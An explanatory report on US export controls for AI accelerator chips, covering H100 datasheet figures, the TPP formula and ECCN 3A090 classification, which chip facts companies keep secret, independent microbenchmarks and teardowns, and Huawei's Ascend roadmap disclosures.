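# Export Controls and Secrecy for AI Chip Specifications

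## What a chip specification says and how export law uses it

Export controls on AI chips require a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain chips abroad. These chips are accelerators, which are built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best known is the H100, which the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022. The United States has restricted sales of the H100 and similar accelerators to China since October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to more chips and more countries. Whether a chip is restricted depends mainly on a few performance figures: how many operations it can do per second, the length of the numbers used in those operations, and, under some rules, how quickly it moves data.

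Most of these figures are public. NVIDIA prints them on datasheets because customers use them to compare chips, so anyone in China can read the figures that make it illegal to ship an H100 there without a license. Other facts about the same chips, such as the detailed circuit design and the settings of the factory's machines, are kept within a few companies.

### The H100 datasheet

AI models' arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers together. Multiplying two tables takes many multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. The industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation.

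A chip has no single speed, because it works faster on shorter numbers. The datasheet therefore gives a separate figure for each number format. FP64 stores a number in 64 bits, FP16 in 16 and FP8 in 8. INT8 also uses 8 bits, but for whole numbers. "Tensor Core" is NVIDIA's name for the circuits on the chip that do nothing but multiply tables of numbers. These are the figures that NVIDIA gives for the SXM version of the H100, a module for servers that hold four or eight of them:

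| Number format | Printed peak, trillion operations per second | Peak without sparsity | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 34 | Scientific simulation |
| FP64 Tensor Core | 67 | 67 | Scientific simulation |
| FP32 | 67 | 67 | General computing |
| TF32 Tensor Core | 989 | about 495 | Training with older FP32 code |
| BF16 and FP16 Tensor Core | 1,979 | about 990 | Training |
| FP8 Tensor Core | 3,958 | 1,979 | Training and running models |
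| INT8 Tensor Core | 3,958 | 1,979 | Running models |

The third column matters because the largest printed numbers assume that the chip can skip some of the work. If at least two of every four neighboring values in a table of numbers are zero, the H100 can skip the multiplications by zero, but the printed figure counts them as if the chip had done them. Engineers call this the sparse figure. The dense figure is the speed on ordinary data, where the chip skips nothing. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, it gave rounded preliminary figures of 2,000 dense and 4,000 sparse for FP8. A developer whose model lacks this pattern of zeros gets the dense speed at best. Export law also counts only the dense figure, so a reader who takes 3,958 from the table starts with twice the number that the law uses.

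Even the dense figure is the chip's peak performance, the most it could do in theory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA calculates peak performance at the "boost" clock speed, which a chip can hold only briefly before it draws too much power and overheats. Measured performance, the speed on a real task, is always lower.

Peak performance is usually the most important figure for training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number that training sets) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take 4.2 × 10²³ operations. One H100 running at its dense FP16 peak would need more than thirteen years. A thousand would need about five days at peak, though in practice they would take a good deal longer. Using FP8 would halve the time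 if the model tolerates the lower precision.

The sheet next lists 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 140 GB, too much for one H100. At 8 bits it takes up 70 GB and fits, with little room left for anything else. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with that memory, matters most once the model is in use. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters again. Reading 70 GB at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the dense FP8 peak. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle most of the time, unless the operator answers many users at once so that one reading of the parameters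 serves them all.

This is why IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats processing power as the usual limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on inference, which means running a finished model. For example, NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as the earlier H100 and runs models faster only because its memory is newer and comes in six stacks rather than five.

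Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips and devices outside its package. On the H100, NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between accelerators, carries 900 GB per second in total, and PCIe, the industry's standard connection to the rest of the server, carries 128 GB per second. When a thousand chips train one model, they have to keep passing partial results to one another, and a slow link leaves them idle however fast each chip is. Interconnect bandwidth hardly matters when running a small model on a single chip.

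The sheet also gives a power rating of up to 700 watts, so eight modules can draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server. The rating guides the design of cooling and power supply but is a poor measure of actual use. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the rating at about two-thirds of the maximum draw.

NVIDIA also uses the name "H100" for more than one product. The NVIDIA datasheet covering the PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot, lists the card's FP8 speed with sparsity as 3,026 teraFLOPS and its memory bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second. A third version, the NVL, has less arithmetic speed than the SXM module but more memory. The differences come partly from how much of the chip NVIDIA switches on. The full design has 144 processing blocks, of which the SXM module uses 132 and the PCIe card 114. A seller checking how the law treats an H100 therefore needs the figures for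 the specific version.

### The control list and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorized exports of them and require licenses.

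Each entry on the list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers). The letter gives the type of item (A is physical goods, D is software, E is technology). The EAR defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

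The seller of a listed item must check where it is going, who will get it and what they will use it for, and must apply for a license if the rules require one for that combination. Listing does not by itself forbid a sale. The same duties apply to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between users within a foreign country.

For AI chips, the most important destinations are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The rules also name Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule in force since November 19, 2026, also lists the countries in groups D:1 and D:4, together with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. For those five countries, the rule exempts companies with a US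 headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

A license can be required because of the customer as well as the destination country. A supplier needs one to sell chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are for a data center in Europe. Since November, a license is also required for chips that will go into a data center that rents out large amounts of computing power to such companies.

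The agencies judge an application under the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for many sales to countries outside D:5.

Companies are more likely to apply for a license when refusal is not the default. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and the agency expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

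That January rule also shows how directly the law relies on datasheets. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H100 SXM is under both limits, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second. The applicant must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power, and explain any change in the figures since the model's launch. It must also promise, among other things, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

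The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If the same H100 goes to China from a warehouse in Singapore, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, the Bureau of Industry and Security still applies a presumption of denial.

### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

NVIDIA designs the H100, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it using a process that TSMC adapted for NVIDIA. A finished chip could travel from Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States, so an ordinary export rule, which applies to goods leaving the country, would not cover it.

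The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by bringing some foreign-made goods under the EAR because of how they were made. In outline, the version for advanced computing covers a chip that meets two conditions. The chip must meet the performance criteria on the control list, and it must be the direct product either of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and American machines, so the second condition excludes very few advanced chips. The rule can cover a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese factory made, even if no American firm buys or sells it.

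In October 2023 BIS extended this version from China to a wider set of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, extended it to the whole world. BIS formally withdrew most of that scheme in November 2026 but, as Morrison Foerster point out, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The EAR therefore apply to such a chip wherever it is. Not every sale needs a license, but the seller goes through the same questions about country, customer and use as an exporter in California.

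### The government's reasons

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that training advanced AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and that such models could help a military design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It said the models could also make military decisions faster and more accurate and improve planning and logistics. The applications it listed include unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic missiles. It also named high-tech surveillance as a concern. The Bureau said that China wants these chips because it aims to overtake the United States and its allies in military strength, and cited the US intelligence community's February 2023 annual threat assessment for that aim. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November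 rule, repeats the concern about weapons and adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

The 2023 rule refers to models with "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications", but a chip that could train one of those could equally train a shopping assistant, and nothing on its datasheet distinguishes the two uses. BIS therefore bases its main control on performance, reasoning that anyone without enough fast chips cannot train the largest models for any purpose.

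Analysts disagree about how much the line achieves. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that the controls make computing power harder and more expensive for rivals to get, but see little current or historical evidence that this kind of performance gap lasts long.

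### What the law restricts

The law restricts both chips, including computers that contain them, and the know-how to make them. Factory instructions and unpublished design files can need a license, just as H100s can. Sharing those instructions or files with a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export.

Export law uses the performance figures to decide which chips are in the first group, but it does not make the figures secret. The EAR generally do not control published information, meaning information available to the public without restriction. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted what Americans may do to support chipmaking in China, a commenter asked it to confirm that the restriction did not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. BIS agreed and wrote the exclusion into the October 2023 rule. NVIDIA can post the H100's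 speed and memory bandwidth on its website for readers in any country, but it still needs a license to send the chip to China.

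## Which facts about a chip are sensitive, and why

Between the H100's published speed and its closely guarded circuit design lie many other facts, such as how fast the chip runs in an AI company's own training, what a large customer pays for it, and what share of the chips on a silicon wafer work (the yield). There are four kinds of fact to keep apart, because different people guard them, by different means and for different lengths of time:

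| Kind of fact | Who guards it | By what means | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published peak figures | The chip's designer | Confidentiality agreements and launch embargoes | Until launch |
| Measured performance on real workloads | Companies that run the chips, and sometimes vendors | Staff contracts and license terms on benchmarking | Until someone else measures it, or the hardware is out of date |
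| Unreleased products, prices, yields and cluster sizes | Designers, factories, cloud companies and AI companies | Confidentiality agreements and limited access inside the company | Months for a product, often years for prices and yields |
| Design and production know-how | Designers and factories | Limited access, contracts, trade-secret law and export licenses | As long as it stays secret and useful |

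A chip designer has to give some outsiders specifications before launch. Server makers need the power rating to plan cooling, and large customers need the speed to plan their orders, so both sign confidentiality agreements. Journalists and reviewers may get the figures, and sometimes a chip, under an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set date and time. A reviewer who breaks the embargo will probably receive the next product late.

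Prices often stay private after launch because large buyers negotiate them. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected about two decades of public figures on NVIDIA's data-center chips, but they had to estimate the price of a single B300, a 2025 model, from information about a version with several chips. They could name 4NP, the manufacturing process that TSMC tailored to NVIDIA's recent chips, but the name does not help a competitor set up the machines.

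License terms can also keep measured performance private. NVIDIA's evaluation license for some of its software and AI models, though not its chips, forbids users to disclose test results without the company's written consent. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) traces such terms to David DeWitt, a computer scientist who worked on databases in the 1980s. Programmers still call them DeWitt clauses.

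Some companies have turned against DeWitt clauses. Databricks, a data-processing company, dropped its own in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) and added a term under which competitors that test its products can no longer forbid Databricks to test theirs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar term, quoted in Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020). According to ConductAtlas' record of the AWS terms, *Benchmark Reciprocity Clause*, customers who publish a test must also disclose enough of their method for others to repeat it.

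### The argument for withholding a fact

Secrecy has costs. Customers choose badly, researchers repeat one another's work, and governments write rules without good figures. Someone who wants to withhold a fact therefore needs all four of these premises:

1. The fact is not otherwise available.
2. A rival company or a foreign state could act on it.
3. Acting on it would change what they can build or sell.
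4. Withholding it costs less than it saves.

The H100's peak speed is not sensitive, because anyone can download the datasheet that lists it. Even if NVIDIA had never published the figure, it would be of little use to a rival designer, who would learn what speed to aim for but not how to reach it. Without the figure, customers could not compare products, and exporters could not declare it to the government as required.

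The share of peak speed that an AI company reaches in training is a harder case. A training run that would take a thousand H100s five days at peak speed takes 12.5 days at 40 percent of peak and about 17 at 30 percent. A company at 30 percent that hears of a competitor's 40 percent learns that it could save a quarter of its computing time by matching it. The company might put more engineers on the problem, but they could not learn from the figure how to divide the model among the chips or when to send data between them. Those methods deserve more protection than the percentage, which some companies already publish. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

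The percentage of peak speed that a company's chips achieve is more revealing in combination with other facts. Multiplying it by the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run gives the total number of operations in training, which is a good guide to the scale of a model. The peak speed is public, so a company that has already disclosed how many chips it used and for how long has more reason to be careful with the percentage.

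Suppose an engineer at a server maker receives a sample of an unreleased accelerator and describes its speed, memory and power to a friend at a rival chip company. The rival cannot get this information elsewhere and can respond by cutting prices, bringing forward its own announcement or raising the clock speed of a chip that is nearly ready. Designing a new chip takes years, so the disclosure mainly affects what the rival sells over the next few months. Customers who hear the news may also stop buying the current model. The case for secrecy is strong until launch day. Withholding the figures until then does little harm, since the designer will publish them anyway. If the engineer also describes unpublished details of the design, the rival may be able to use them for years, and export law may treat the conversation as a transfer of technology.

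The size of a cluster (a group of chips that work together) is hard to hide completely. A hundred thousand H100 modules can draw 70 megawatts at their rated power, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling, and outsiders can roughly estimate the number of chips from a site's electricity supply. The exact number still has commercial value. Competitors could use it to judge how large a model the owner can train next, and a supplier could see how much the owner depends on it. Learning the number may not change what a foreign state builds, because a state that wants computing power will already be buying or making as many chips as it can. A company under sanctions has a much stronger reason to keep its cluster sizes secret, because they can show how many chips it has managed to obtain.

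### What a buyer can measure

The main objection to keeping a chip's performance secret is that anyone who buys or rents the chip can measure it. Researchers do this with microbenchmarks, small programs that exercise one part of a chip many times and record how long it takes. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. The researchers, at universities in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, tested the PCIe card of the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA scaled back in response to US export restrictions.

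Luo and colleagues timed the memory by storing a chain of addresses in it, each giving the location of the next. The chip had to finish one read before it could begin the next, so the average time per step was the actual delay. They then lengthened the chain. The delay rose whenever the chain outgrew one of the chip's caches, which are small, fast stores for data in current use, so the chain's length at that point indicated the cache's size. The fastest cache took about 33 clock cycles and the main memory 656. The large shared cache took about 265 cycles at first, but the delay climbed toward 502 once the chain filled more than about half of it. The researchers attribute this to the cache's two partitions, since each processing block is nearer to one and takes longer to reach the other.

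The arithmetic tests repeated the instructions that multiply tables of numbers. The H800 card's dense FP16 peak is 756.5 teraFLOPS. With tables full of zeros, which need less power, the card reached about 728 teraFLOPS. With random numbers it reached 665, because it came close to its 350-watt power limit and lowered its clock speed. When the same instruction ran at least two billion times, the speed settled at 583 teraFLOPS, 77 percent of the peak.

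Speed also depended on the programmer's skill. An older kind of instruction, which the H800 still accepts, averaged only 63 percent of peak. In a full multiplication of large matrices, a program that used the chip's dedicated unit for moving data ran at close to 600 teraFLOPS, compared with about 450 for one that did not. Luo and colleagues published the figures and their code, so a reader anywhere can learn which instructions to use.

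Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, did similar work at the University of Delaware on the B200, from the generation after the H100. They timed a single multiplication instruction by making each one wait for the result of the one before, and measured the highest speed by issuing many independent instructions. A single instruction took about 11 cycles on the B200 whatever the size of the tables, compared with 32 to 128 cycles on the older generation. They report reaching about 96 percent of the peak speed in most number formats. They calculated that peak themselves from the number of processing blocks, the operations per cycle and the clock speed.

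The paper's speed figures need more caution than its delay figures. One table gives the B200's FP8 speed as about 1,925 teraFLOPS and another gives 3,851. The paper gives 3,027 for the H200, which is far above NVIDIA's dense peak of 1,979 for the H100, which uses the same processor, and almost identical to NVIDIA's sparse figure for the H100 PCIe card. A published independent measurement can therefore still leave a buyer unsure how fast the chip is.

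Researchers can also learn about a design from cheaper chips of the same generation. Five months before the B200 study, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) examined Blackwell on a GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card. Measurement can also supply figures that the vendor leaves out. NVIDIA's datasheet for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card, gives no FP64 speed, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) reports a measured 1.85 teraFLOPS. Memory bandwidth on the same test setup was 1,490 GB per second, against a nominal 1,792.

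All this supports the objection for performance, but much less so for design and production know-how. Knowing that a cache responds in 265 cycles does not tell an engineer how to design one that fast. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran timed the B200's multiplication circuits but did not measure how many stages an operation passes through. They say only that the constant delay is consistent with one type of layout. A timing test also cannot reveal the circuit drawings, the yield or the factory's machine settings.

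Taking a chip apart reveals some facts that timing cannot. *Surprise* (heise online) reported that the analysis company TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, sanded down its processor and found technology from TSMC, which is not allowed to make chips for Huawei. TechInsights later examined several samples of a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that TechInsights concluded TSMC had made the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei could not keep its suppliers secret just by restricting what employees said, because it could not stop customers from reselling cards.

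The objection also depends on researchers having access to the chip. Outsiders cannot rent a chip before launch, and some chips are available in only one country. Huawei planned to open a cloud service with its Ascend 950 chips in China on September 30, 2026 and to the rest of the world on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Until such a service opens to them, most foreign researchers have to rely on the company's own figures.

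### Surveys and shared benchmarks

Much of this information is already public. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas et al., 2025) lists the peak speed and power of about 125 accelerators and related systems, gathered from research papers, the trade press and company benchmarks. It includes the H100, the versions that NVIDIA adapted to export restrictions, and Huawei's Ascend 910A, 910B and 910C. The US Defense Department funded the survey, and the paper is marked as approved for unlimited public release, so it would be hard to argue that its peak figures are secrets of national importance.

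The survey is less reliable on who makes the chips. It says that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC now makes the 910B and 910C, but TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in samples of both. Reuther and colleagues could collect speeds from company announcements, but a company has good reason not to name a forbidden supplier in them.

The main public source of measured performance is MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit the time their systems take to train or run specified models, and MLCommons publishes the results along with the number of chips. In June 2023, for example, NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave submitted a result in which 3,584 H100s completed a training test based on the language model GPT-3 in just under eleven minutes. A competitor can estimate from such results what share of peak performance a well-tuned system reaches. But companies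 choose whether to take part, and their engineers tune the software for the test, so the results are a better guide to what NVIDIA's best programmers can achieve than to an ordinary customer's training run. They also give no information about the models that AI companies keep to themselves.

### Huawei's change of practice

Huawei announced in 2018 that it would enter chipmaking, but went quiet about the effort after the United States sanctioned it in 2019. It began discussing its chip plans publicly again on September 18, 2025 (Goh and Pan, *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*, 2025). In a keynote speech that day, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, gave figures for chips that were up to three years from going on sale.

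Xu said that the Ascend 950 would deliver 1,000 teraFLOPS in FP8 and exchange data with other chips at 2 terabytes per second. The version for training would have 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and arrive at the end of 2026. The Ascend 960 would double the computing speed a year later, and the 970 would double it again in late 2028. Huawei also released the technical specification of the connection between its chips and promised to publish most of the software that runs on them. Xu even said that more than 300 large systems were in use, each with up to 384 chips.

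Outsiders can use a number like that to estimate chip volumes. 300 full systems would contain about 115,000 chips. A year later, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei put the total at more than 1,000 systems, which would mean about 384,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 alone, so the announced systems may account for less than half of its production.

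Huawei became open about peak speed, but outsiders still mostly had to infer production and prices. Epoch AI based its estimates on press reports, teardowns and a purported photograph of a chip. It expects SMIC to make most of the Ascend 950's processor dies and suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve the yield, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect. It puts the price of the training version at around $20,000 but says no authoritative figure exists.

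Figures for future chips are also less dependable than figures for chips on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, Huawei revised its plans in September 2026. It brought the first Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027. It also lowered the 970's FP8 speed from 4,000 to 3,600 teraFLOPS and raised its 4-bit speed from 8,000 to 14,000. A rival that had designed a product to beat the 2025 figures would have used the wrong specifications. Huawei had also announced a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, but the one it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024. It said such systems were in large-scale commercial use but gave no details.

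Companies announce chips early mainly because their customers plan early. A customer about to build a data center needs to know whether to buy now or wait, and programmers need time to adapt their software. Xu introduced the plans by saying customers and partners had raised many requirements and hopes for the Ascend chips. An early announcement can also keep customers from committing to a competitor. This matters a great deal to Huawei because its current chips are weak. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of the four-year-old H100. A promise to double the speed every year gives buyers a reason to accept the weaker chips.

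Huawei may have had political reasons too. The speech came a day before the US and Chinese presidents spoke by phone, and Goh and Pan report that its timing was likely to look deliberate. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told them that Huawei's openness reflected fewer limits on chip production in China and growing confidence that US export controls no longer threatened it. Her point about production looks doubtful a year later, because Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand in China.

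The reasons for secrecy are strongest for production details. If Huawei named a foreign supplier, it would show US officials where to tighten enforcement. If it published its yields, competitors and customers could estimate its costs. Claiming a manufacturing advance is safer than revealing the method behind it. Huawei claimed such an advance in May 2026, although Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) called it unclear whether the company could use it to reach the cutting edge.

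Even peak figures can help an opponent. Xu used NVIDIA's published plans to claim that Huawei's system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of an unreleased NVIDIA system. Epoch AI then used Huawei's published plans to argue that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030. American supporters of export controls can cite that forecast as evidence that the controls work.

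## Total processing performance: from datasheet to legal category

To determine a chip's legal category, an exporter needs to know its peak speed, the bit length of the numbers it processes at that speed, its die area, and whether its maker designed it or markets it for data centers. NVIDIA has published all of this for the H100, so anyone can classify that chip with simple arithmetic.

### The formula

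The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry for ECCN 3A090. Its technical notes give the exact definition of TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could in theory do each second. BIS put the 2 in the formula because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The datasheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, already includes this doubling, so an exporter can just multiply it by the bit length.

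In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers or 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Multiplying operations per second by bit length offsets the speed that chips gain from shorter numbers, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score for both.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The running total to which the chip adds the result can be longer without affecting the score. For example, when the H100 multiplies FP16 numbers and adds the products to a 32-bit total, the bit length is 16.

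The speed must be the highest theoretically possible, which BIS assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. (The 2025 text reads "in annual or brochure", apparently a misprint.) An exaggerated claim in a brochure therefore raises the chip's legal score. Only dense speeds count. If a chip's scores differ by bit length, the highest score counts.

Summing over processing units is simple for an H100, because the datasheet speed already covers all 132 of its active processing blocks. The sum matters more for newer chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's processors grew almost as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, and the company began building them from more than one die with the Blackwell generation. A chip's TPP is the total for all its dies, so a designer cannot halve it by splitting the processor into two dies in the same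 package.

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimeters. That area includes only logic dies, which compute rather than store data, and only those with non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat, and nearly all advanced processors use them. Memory stacks and logic dies from older, planar processes do not count. Without these limits, a designer could lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package.

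### Classifying the H100 and the A100

The upper tier of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The H100 SXM has a dense FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824. The FP8 calculation, 1,979 × 8, gives 15,832, and the small difference comes from datasheet rounding. The 64-bit Tensor Core speed gives only 67 × 64, or 4,288, so someone classifying the chip from that line alone would put it below 4,800. NVIDIA gives the die area as 814 square millimeters, which makes the performance density about 19.4.

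The A100, NVIDIA's previous data-center chip, came out in 2020. It has a dense FP16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second and a die of 826 square millimeters:

| | H100 SXM | A100 | Threshold in 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 peak, trillion operations per second | 989 | 312 | |
| TPP (peak × 16 bits) | 15,824 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Applicable die area, square millimeters | 814 | 826 | |
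| Performance density | 19.4 | 6.04 | 5.92, if TPP is at least 1,600 |

The H100's figures are more than three times both thresholds. The A100 exceeds the first by 4 percent and the second by 2 percent, so BIS evidently set the thresholds just below the A100's figures. If NVIDIA slowed the A100 by about 4 percent, to just under 300 trillion operations per second, the chip would fall below both thresholds and into the lower tier, 3A090.b. Such small margins give chipmakers a reason to redesign, and NVIDIA has sold several chips designed to stay under the limits.

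A die of 811 square millimeters, almost the size of these two chips, has a density of 5.92 when its TPP is 4,800, so the two tests are nearly equivalent for dies that large. The density test matters for smaller chips. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that without it, a buyer could get the same computing power by purchasing more of a smaller data-center chip. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it. If it were cut into tenths, each piece would have a TPP of 1,582 and escape the entry altogether. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would considerably increase networking costs and reduce speed.

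Classifying the H100 takes three steps:

1. Its TPP is above 4,800, so it meets the first test in 3A090.a. The exporter does not need the density.
2. A note to the entry exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The H100 is too fast for this exemption, whatever its purpose.
3. The purpose still affects whether the seller can avoid applying for a full license. The 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), under which a seller can ship some chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for its answer. In 3A090.a, only chips not designed or marketed for data centers qualify. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a data-center product, so the exception is not available.

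The same reasoning gives the same result for the A100. A gaming card with a TPP above 4,800, such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, is also in 3A090.a, but its seller can use the exception if the other conditions are met. Under 3A090.b, sellers of data center chips can use the exception, and chips for other purposes are outside the entry completely.

Every part of the classification is a calculation except whether the chip counts as a data-center chip. It does if the seller markets it for data centers, even if the engineers designed it for gaming.

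The exporter then checks the destination, the customer and the use. The 2025 text requires a license to export chips in 3A090.a to any country. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule replaced that requirement with narrower ones, but the rule still uses TPP. A data center can provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP, summed over its chips, before its suppliers need a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 H100s. At 15,824 TPP each, 750 H100s total 11.9 million TPP.

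### Why BIS replaced the 2022 wording

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, already had a threshold of 4,800. It multiplied bit length by TOPS (trillions of operations per second) but did not define "operations". Commenters told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition either. One pointed out that a technical note included "bit-manipulation operations", which could cover almost any kind of data processing. Another asked how to rate programmable chips, which have no fixed computing ability until a customer configures them.

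How operations are counted can decide a chip's category. The A100 scores 2,496, just over half the threshold, if a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation, but 4,992, which exceeds the threshold, if it counts as two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government experts, but decided that a simpler formula would work better. The new notes named one operation, the multiply-accumulate, and specified how to count it.

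The 2022 version had a second condition, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS told one commenter in 2023 that it was keeping this condition, but neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b contains it. Two chips that differ only in connection speed now get the same score.

BIS also explained how a chip's category affects the machine that contains it. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contain only one controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then evade the rule by putting chips into larger products. But it said that ECCN 4A090, the entry for computers, covers only general-purpose machines. It gave DNA sequencers and network security appliances as examples of equipment it would not classify there.

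### Earlier scores for computers

BIS had made a similar revision before. From 1991 to 2006, it rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. One threshold was 6 million operations per second, about the speed of an Intel 386, a personal-computer processor from the 1980s.

By the early 2000s, CTP was ranking computers badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) attributes this partly to operations on short numbers. Makers of cheap processors had added circuits for these operations to handle sound and video. CTP counted the operations, which could double an ordinary machine's apparent scientific power. It also rated clusters of off-the-shelf processors as highly as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at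 once and which the government considered much more important to national security.

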